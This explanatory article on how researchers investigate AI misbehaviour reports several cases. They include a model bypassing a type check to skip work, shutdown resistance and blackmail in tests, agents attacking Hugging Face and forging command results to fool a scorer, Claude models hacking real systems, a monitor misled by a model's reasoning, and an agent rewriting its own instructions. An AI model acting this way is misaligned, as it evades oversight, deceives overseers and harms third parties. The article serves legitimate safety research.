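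Changing one thing at a time missed some causes. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several other motives. Similarly, in the network with a backup unit, deleting one unit at a time suggested that neither mattered. The model's own explanations were also a poor guide to the causes. It cited many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often. Ethics also doesn't explain who received warnings. When the researchers changed the recipient, the model warned the company's board in 88% of runs but a regulator in only 23%, which suggests that the recipient's financial stake also mattered.

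Such experiments need the saved message history and snapshots of the file system. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, even these may not be enough if the model used live websites or other outside services, which may respond differently the next time. Another language model can simulate the missing responses, but this makes the replay an approximation. Companies also have to monitor their agents, and the monitoring must raise few false alarms because each investigation takes a lot of work.

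### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

The fullest worked example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model. The researchers gave it the small job of improving type checking in a software library. A type checker finds places where code uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where a number belongs. The model had to set up the checker to run before every commit (a saved change to the code), add a marker file and commit it. The library was already full of type errors, so the new check blocked the model's commit. The model could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

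The model's written reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested it was avoiding work, along with claims that its approach was more proper than the user's. To test whether it was avoiding work, the researchers reduced the number of errors. If it was, it should then use the workaround less often, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors decreased.

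That result alone could also mean that the model thought such a big clean-up was not part of the job. The researchers therefore described the situation to the model in the third person and asked what the programmer should do. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did. Together, the two results are good evidence that the model deliberately used the workaround to save effort.

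The researchers next tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They reasoned that if it did, it might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. A narrow review would miss the workaround, while a broad one would reveal it. A model trying to hide the workaround should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing all the errors. The researchers never saw this pattern.

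The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They are much less confident in the second conclusion, because there are other reasons a model might not hide what it did. It might have recognised the test, been confused by the choice of review, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it.

A calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose the investigators start with a 50% belief that the model knew it was doing wrong, and that their test would catch 30% of models that knew and would never accuse an innocent one. After finding nothing, their belief should be:

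*0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41*

The result has barely changed them. If the test caught 95% of such models, the same formula would give 0.05, and finding nothing would be strong evidence that the model wasn't hiding anything. Nobody knows the review test's catch rate. To estimate it, researchers would have to try the test on models they already know are hiding something.

### Shutdown and blackmail

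Two other cases in the post concern self-preservation, one of the motives that most worry safety researchers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated a test in which models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They found that the resistance from Gemini, Google's model, reflected ambiguity about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they clarified that the shutdown instruction came first, the resistance disappeared.

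This evidence is unusually clean because the researchers changed the factor they thought was causing the behaviour, and the behaviour disappeared completely. If the model had a strong drive to stay running, the behaviour should have persisted in at least some runs after the clarification. The experiment can't rule out a weaker drive that a clear order overrides, but the result can be explained without one.

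Hopman and colleagues studied a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.1 faces deletion and can blackmail a person to prevent it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The model resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with that instruction, and still did so in 18% of runs without it.

The instruction was clearly a major cause, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how the model would behave without such an instruction. But the result doesn't establish the motive. The instruction might have created a concern with survival that the model otherwise lacks, or brought out one it already had. In separate work, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which counts against both explanations. It is still unclear what led to blackmail in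 nearly one run in five.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

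The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an unauthorised message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not test their explanations by rerunning the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

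Many of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found overlapping motives: 97 hoped to learn about or gain access to the program that scored them, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents or the group. The classifier judged that interest in the scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. Often an agent had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

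The evidence about what the agents knew is more direct. In the transcripts the investigators sampled, agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. This is misalignment by the post's definition, although the apparent aim was to pass a test. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

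METR calls its answers preliminary. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI assistants based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also lacked the time to check the motive counts carefully.

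The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained false command results, which the agents had forged to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. All the forgeries that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to spot. The investigators also found that agents rarely tried to deceive people. The clearest examples were misleading descriptions attached to malicious files, but the automated search could have missed more serious ones.

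The agreed scope left out several questions that matter for judging the model, so the investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic could still run the models involved in its own incidents, so its September assessment relies much more on experiments. The company examined four incidents, three of them in depth. In each, Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, which meant breaking into a practice target to find a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it attacked real systems.

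In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe these systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

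The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed the results of its commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems, so the model could recognise the signs. During the incident, after much work on the task, it had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

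Anthropic then restarted the model from two points in the transcript, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. When restarted just before it committed to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

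A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model immediately in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions outweigh its instructions.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It had come across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript and counting how often the model went on to access the company's system:

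| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed the system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit ban in the user's message | 0% |

Signs that the attack was unauthorised changed the model's behaviour a lot, but more proof that the company was real had almost no effect. These results explain the behaviour better than the model's own statements could, because it claimed to have authorisation in 75% of answers but always backed down when asked who had given it.

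Reruns can also show that a model behaved better in one run than it usually does. In the third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs, so the original decision may have been luck. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the figure to zero, so the name did matter.

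Anthropic is fairly confident about the two faults but much less confident about what the models believed. It found no proof that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and it could not identify a single cause in the model's training. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company was also investigating its own product, though it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

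These cases are hard to classify as either misalignment or mistake. Opus 4.7 thought it had permission, which makes the attack a mistake by the post's definition. Mythos 5 may have persuaded itself of something false, so it is unclear whether it "knew" anything at the crucial moment. Anthropic counts both biased reasoning and recklessness as misalignment. Anthropic's broader definition seems better for deciding what to fix, because a model that readily persuades itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous whether or not it is sincere.

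### Why motives stay uncertain

A model's action could have a motive that would not occur to a person. Few people would have guessed that Opus 4.5 invented search results because it thought it was under attack. Counterfactual experiments narrow the possibilities, but changing only one thing is hard. Removing a sentence about ethics from a file, for example, may also make the file shorter, less alarming or less relevant to investors. A prediction may therefore fail because of a flaw in the experiment, so *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives more weight to a specific prediction that comes true than to one that fails.

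A model may also recognise that it is in an experiment. Aditya and Gerson distinguish between merely noticing that a situation seems artificial and working out what the researchers are measuring, then adjusting behaviour to suit. Only the second gives the model a clear way to game the test. In their email experiment, results were almost the same whether or not the model mentioned a possible test, which suggests the first kind of recognition. That comparison only covers suspicions that the model wrote down.

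The problem is especially awkward for Anthropic's incidents, where the central question is whether the model could tell a simulation from reality. When the company simulated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. That conclusion is correct in a simulation, so these runs can't show whether the model reached it through bias or good judgment.

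In real incidents, finding no cover-up is similarly limited evidence about motive. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of its four cases, which is reassuring about what happened. But a model that treats everything around it as part of an exercise has little reason to hide what it is doing.

The approach also depends on written reasoning that people can read. Even if a monitor could answer any yes-or-no question about a model perfectly, investigators would still need to know which questions to ask, and they get their ideas from the reasoning. But the reasoning can also be misleading. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to judge that nothing was wrong. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, their results and the user's messages, it flagged about half.

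### What internal readings could add

If future models write down less of their reasoning, readings of their activations could become another source of hypotheses. These readings could also help check whether a model's statements match its internal state, which is how Anthropic used them.

Anthropic applied natural-language autoencoders to the 234 steps at which Mythos 5 had explicitly described its environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoders' description suggested that the environment was real. A second tool looked for activations that usually come before particular words. It found those for words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar comparison sentences. Anthropic considers both results only weak evidence of unspoken doubt. The autoencoders are known to make errors,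 and a description of the model as "building a justification" may only reflect the argument the model is writing at that moment.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to be broadly convincing, so even a clearer reading might not persuade anyone outside the laboratory. For now, such readings may be more useful for choosing the next experiment. If a reading suggests that the model suspected at a particular step that it was in a simulation, investigators can restart the run there, tell the model plainly that the system is real, and see whether it still misbehaves.

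## How well does the comparison with medicine hold?

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack, something no pathologist can do with a patient. Models are easier to study than patients in other ways too, but doctors also have some advantages, and both fields are prone to the same kinds of false finding.

### Where models are easier to study

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists practical advantages that AI researchers have over neuroscientists. A neuroscientist can record only some of a brain's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and the recordings are noisy. An AI researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and repeat any recording on the same unchanged neurons. Even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show how strong each connection is, whereas a network's weights give the strength of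 every connection.

AI researchers can also share a specimen. Laboratory animals die, human volunteers are available only for a limited time, and no two brains have the same neurons. Copies of an open model are identical, so when Olah's group reports that neuron 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, anyone can examine that same neuron.

Researchers can also intervene more easily in a model than in a brain. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with light, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that replacing one internal representation with another, the equivalent of patching, is often technically infeasible in a brain. Ethics also limits what researchers may do to a living brain. Outsiders lose some of these advantages when a company lets them send text to a model but not look inside it.

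Researchers have better access to AI models than to brains, but this has not yet given them a matching level of understanding. Brain research may also be a less proven standard than the word "MRI" suggests. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that there is little empirical evidence that neuroscientists' usual analysis tools work well, and proposes testing them on artificial networks.

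### What doctors have that AI researchers lack

A doctor can recognise high blood pressure because earlier doctors measured many people and established a normal range. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, calls the lack of such ranges for AI models "the absence of normal". For example, nobody knows how active a feature for deception should be in a healthy model, so a high reading is hard to interpret.

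Normal ranges may also be harder to establish for models than for people. Human anatomy is similar enough from one person to the next that neuroscientists can name a region for recognising faces. Jeong scanned three small language models of similar size and found that activity was spread evenly across the layers in Google's Gemma but concentrated almost entirely in the first two layers in Meta's Llama. Either pattern would look abnormal if the other model were taken as the standard.

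Doctors also have many confirmed cases. A radiologist can compare a scan with what a surgeon later found, and learn from mistakes. AI researchers have few confirmed cases of hidden harmful aims that arose on their own, so they plant faults in models, as in the 56 models of AuditBench. These planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Having few cases also makes it hard to measure how reliable a test is. If a test catches 9 out of 10 confirmed cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

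The biggest difference is that developers can train a model against the scanner, which is the reason for Amodei's warning about the X-ray. A tumour does not change its appearance because a radiologist has learned to spot it, but training hid the backdoors in Khilar's eight models without removing them. Even without a deliberate penalty, a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes the scan may have either removed the fault or made it undetectable to the scan.

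### Screening for a rare fault

Rare faults in models cause the same false-alarm problem as rare harmful prompts. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, 10 of which have a hidden harmful aim. The test catches 90% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harmful aim | 9 | 1 | 10 |
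| No harmful aim | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The regulator gets 58 or 59 alarms, of which only 9 are right:

*share of alarms that are right = 9 / 58.5 = 0.15*

The test also misses one harmful model, but a clean result still lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 1% to about 0.1%.

Doctors usually follow a positive screening test with a different kind of test, such as a biopsy. If the regulator's second test had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, 10 or 11 models would test positive both times, and about 8 of them would be harmful. The two tests together would miss about 2 of the 10 harmful models. But two readings of the same activations may well share the same errors, so a counterfactual experiment or a search of the training data would probably be a better second test.

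The example makes the regulator's job look easier than it is. Nobody knows what share of real models have hidden harmful aims, so nobody can calculate what share of alarms would be correct. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and each model may have millions of users. A missed fault is present in every copy of the model, so it could affect many of those users, whereas a missed diagnosis usually harms one patient.

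### Reverse inference

A scan can also mislead when the measurement is correct. Pictures of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. But an active amygdala doesn't show that someone is afraid, because learning, surprise and attention activate it too, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains. Inferring a mental process from brain activity is called *reverse inference*.

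Poldrack argues in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) that reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, is not logically valid but can still provide some evidence. The evidence is stronger when the region is rarely active without that process. Recognising a psychopath from a brain scan, as in Amodei's story, is a reverse inference. So is concluding that a model is lying because a "deception" feature is active.

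A feature's label can also be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning in a small Gemma model. One turned out to respond to a style of sentence that began with a purpose ("To solve this...") and continued with words such as "first", "then" and "must". Text with no reasoning could activate it strongly, while paraphrases of the reasoning sometimes failed to.

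Some labels are accurate. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested a feature labelled as expressing regret, mourning and sadness. The feature responded to words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and strengthening it turned a cheerful continuation about summer into a sad one. For other features in the study, neither the texts that activated them nor the effects of strengthening them matched the label. A label is therefore more trustworthy if someone has looked for texts that should activate the feature but don't, and texts that activate it but shouldn't.

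Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with their data. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes using a kind of sparse autoencoder to separate the mixed signals of biological neurons, such as dopamine neurons that respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how noticeable it is. A person still has to label the resulting components, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones.

### The dead salmon

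In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a response to the photographs, using a threshold that a voxel with no real response would pass about one time in 1,000. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

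With 8,064 tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance. The number can easily be higher because neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, so false positives come in clusters that look like real brain activity. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests, so keeping the risk of any false positive at 5% would require each voxel to pass a threshold of about 0.0006%. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and no voxel passed either.

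The mistake was common at the time. A later journal article on the salmon reports that only 60% to 75% of the relevant studies in five neuroscience journals had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 researchers had done so. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, which honours research that makes people laugh and then think. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

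*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon experiment with a language model. The researchers took BERT, an early Google model, and replaced all its weights with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activations that differed between positive and negative reviews. Without correcting for multiple tests, they found "significant" correlations in the random network. A simple probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

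A correction would remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations. The probe can learn to tell them apart using information already in the sentence, even though the network has learned nothing about films.

Researchers have found that most of the field's methods can produce plausible results even on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which researchers used sparse autoencoders to find apparently meaningful features in such networks, and others in which they found circuits. Maps of which parts of a picture matter to an image classifier can also look plausible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights.

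A fairer test compares the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on BERT and on 100 randomised versions of it, and calculated:

*p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)*

If 3 of the 100 random networks matched the trained one, *p* would be 4 / 101, or about 0.04. A small *p* means random networks seldom do as well as the trained one.

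For sentiment, the probes on the trained BERT easily beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the probes passed the test only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia, another small language model. Much of this information was already present in the vectors for the place names before any layer had processed them. By the last layers, though, probes on the trained model clearly did better than probes on versions with randomised layers, so the model had learned to represent geography more explicitly.

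A probe can still work well as an alarm for harmful requests even if the information it uses comes straight from the words of the request. The comparison with random networks matters when someone claims that the model has *worked out* that a request is harmful.

### Rival explanations

Comparisons with random networks expose only some false findings. Several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons for this.

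*Underspecification*, which mainly affects readings, means that many explanations fit the data. Suppose that in every training example the two numbers in an activation are equal, such as (2, 2) for "yes" and (−2, −2) for "no". A probe that uses only the first number classifies every training example correctly, and so does a probe that uses only the second. For a new activation of (3, −1), the first probe gives "yes" and the second gives "no", and we cannot tell from the training data which is right.

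*Overdetermination*, which mainly affects interventions, means that the network really does have several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour alone. The paper's example resembles the network with a backup unit. An input of 0 or 1 goes to two units, *A* and *B*, which both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher might propose that the circuit consists of *A* alone, *B* alone, or both. The quality of an explanation *e* is its average error over a chosen set of questions:

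*L(e) = average difference between the network's answer and the answer that e predicts*

The problem is *identifiable* if a single explanation has the lowest error. If the inputs 0 and 1 are equally common, the errors are:

| Proposed circuit | Normal run | *A* forced to 1 | *B* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| *B* alone | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both units | 0% | 0% | 0% |

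On normal runs, all three explanations fit the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally simple. Forcing *A* to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which would not happen if the output depended on *B* alone. The two interventions together leave only the correct explanation.

Replacing an activation, as Anthropic did when it swapped Texas for California, is an intervention of this kind. But even successful replacements can mislead. If researchers have enough freedom in choosing which combination of activations counts as, say, the "state" variable, they can make an explanation fit a network that doesn't work that way.

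### What better statistics can fix

Some of the remedies take little computation. Twenty random networks are enough to bring *p* below 0.05, and for a large model, randomising one block of layers or shuffling the labels may be enough. Researchers can also repeat an analysis with different data and settings, and report how much the explanation changes. If several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

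Combining methods helps too, as it did with the Texas step. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) attributes the field's most overconfident claims to using one technique without others to calibrate it.

None of these methods guarantees the right explanation. A comparison with random networks can show that a finding depends on training, but two competing explanations of a trained network may both pass that test. More data of the same kind makes the estimates more precise but doesn't show which explanation is correct. Further interventions can only rule out some explanations, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between them. In the two-unit example, by contrast, the researchers knew where both paths were.

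Researchers also choose which explanations to consider and which questions to ask, and a convenient choice can make their favourite explanation look best. Disclosing these choices lets readers judge them but doesn't correct them. Brain research gives reason for caution, because separate teams have reached different conclusions from the same scans even when asking the same question.

These standards would be excessive for exploratory work, such as using a natural-language autoencoder to get ideas for an experiment. But a company that cites a reading as evidence that its model is safe needs to address plausible rival explanations.

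### Model Medicine and its scanner

Jeong takes the comparison with medicine more literally than anyone else. *Model Medicine* proposes a whole discipline with 15 branches, including anatomy, genetics and therapeutics. In Jeong's view, interpretability researchers have learned to describe the organs of AI models but not to diagnose or treat their diseases. The most developed part of the proposal is Neural MRI, an open-source program that groups existing methods under the names of five hospital scans:

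| Hospital scan | What it shows in a patient | What Neural MRI examines | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy | The number, size and arrangement of layers | Description of the design |
| T2 | Fluid and swelling | Statistics of the stored weights | Autopsy of the weights |
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen during a task | Activations while the model processes a prompt | MRI-style reading |
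| Diffusion tensor imaging | Water moving along nerve fibres | The effect of corrupting or replacing activations | Mechanistic intervention |
| FLAIR | Damage that bright fluid would otherwise hide | Unusual activations and attention patterns | Mostly MRI-style reading |

Reading several scans together is good practice in a hospital and probably also for models. But the individual scans correspond only loosely to their medical counterparts. Diffusion imaging tracks the movement of water without disturbing the brain, whereas Neural MRI deliberately corrupts activations, which is closer to an experiment with brain damage. The "T1 scan" mostly shows what the model's designers already know. Using "MRI" for everything from weight statistics to patching also obscures the differences in what each method can show.

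Jeong supports the tool with four cases, most of them based on the single prompt "The capital of France is". In the first, Jeong scans Gemma and treats the result as healthy, although one model can't establish a normal range. The second is the comparison of three models, which led Jeong to give up the idea of a universal normal. Jeong instead recommends comparing a model with itself, for example before and after further training, as in model diffing.

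The third case does this by disturbing 10 parts of Gemma in three ways each. None of the 30 changes altered its most likely next word, which Jeong takes as a sign of robustness. But that word was "a", with a probability of only 21%, so its stability doesn't show that the model's knowledge of France was stable. The test also disturbed only one part at a time, so it can't show what would happen if several failed together.

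The fourth case makes the boldest claim, that a scan can predict how a model will respond to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jeong disturbed three models before and after this training and counted how often their most likely next word changed:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0 of 30 | 8 of 24 |
| Llama | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
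| Qwen | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Jeong's explanation is that Gemma had to build a new, fragile circuit to answer "Paris", while Llama strengthened a circuit it already had and Qwen's was too established to change much. This is plausible, but Jeong worked out the rule from the same three models it explains, and each model followed a different pattern. A real test would be to scan new models and record the predictions before tuning the models.

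None of the four cases involves a model with a known hidden fault, so they provide no estimate of how many such faults Neural MRI would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Jeong accepts that the tool "cannot diagnose a model" and compares it to a brain scan, which can't diagnose depression without an interview and a history.

Medical thinking is more useful when it discourages a hasty diagnosis. In an earlier simulation in which AI agents competed to survive, a Mistral model survived 95% of the time with one assigned persona and 15% with another. Jeong first classified this as a disorder but later withdrew the diagnosis. A cardiologist doesn't diagnose heart disease solely from an irregular heartbeat during a treadmill test, and the simulation was likewise a stress test. The same caution applies to laboratory tests such as the blackmail scenario.

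Jeong also describes an agent that could edit the file containing its own instructions. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of those changes itself, including one that gave it the right to push back against human instructions. The file's edit history showed these changes, but comparing the agent's weights before and after would have missed them because the weights never changed.

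## Do readings of a model's internals add anything to its transcript?

An accurate reading of a model's activations adds nothing if a reader could learn the same thing from the transcript. Researchers test whether a tool helps by giving the same problem to investigators with and without it and comparing how often they succeed. The comparison requires problems with known answers, so most of these tests use models in which researchers have deliberately planted faults.

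### Anthropic's auditing game

In early 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). This is the model with the chocolate habit described earlier. It learned from invented documents that its grader had 52 biases, then learned to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so.

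The three teams that succeeded could look inside the model and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange text with it. The result shows that access matters, but not which kind of access made the difference. A team that noticed the chocolate could have searched the training documents for it and found an explicit description of the bias, without reading any activations.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replayed the game with AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do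 worse on other models. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder later found the objective without the training data, so in this game a good reading of the model's internals could make up for not having that data.

The original model's text also sometimes revealed its biases. When researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy from Llama 3.3 70B, and both methods failed after they trained it not to confess. They found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active where the model exploited a bias and on the documents about the biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers already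 knew what they were looking for. They did not run an auditing game on the copy, so they could not say whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the biases.

A second game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), left the same question open. A team tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. It didn't use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After learning the answers, the team tried autoencoders on two of the models and remained "largely divided" on whether the autoencoders would have helped.

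### AuditBench

A game with one model can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench, the set of models with planted behaviours described earlier, allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues built it from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a separate model for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour (conversations or documents) and two ways of training the model not to confess (a weaker or a stronger method), which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

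The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
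| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message, set up by a helper | 53.2% |
| Many answers that a helper begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked entirely with text. Their advantage came from the helper, which wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, the agent often ignored the technique. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, the agent never did.

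Five of the tools read or altered activations, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same weaker training against confession, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat. The gains therefore came on the models to which Minder and colleagues' warning about narrow training most applies. Nobody knows which of these models a model with a real hidden fault would resemble.

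Some tools had clear successes that the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the document-trained version with weaker training, chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, activation oracles in 14, and two of the text tools in 15 each. For the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. But having the model write the user's messages revealed the secret in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the imagined users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

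Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence but the agent didn't use it. For example, one model wrote code that returned the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Pushing models towards honesty was counterproductive, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools, so AuditBench measures the combination of tool and agent.

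### CHIVE

The most direct test of whether readings of a model's internals add to its transcript comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which uses behaviours that nobody planted. Its method is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. All four authors had helped develop at least one of the tools it tested, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

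CHIVE finds and investigates odd behaviour in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. An AI agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, samples new responses after each edit and measures how much the rate changes.
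4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing this function:

*randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min*

Here *random* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and *floor* rounds down. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled the model. Showing the function without the surrounding code made almost no difference.

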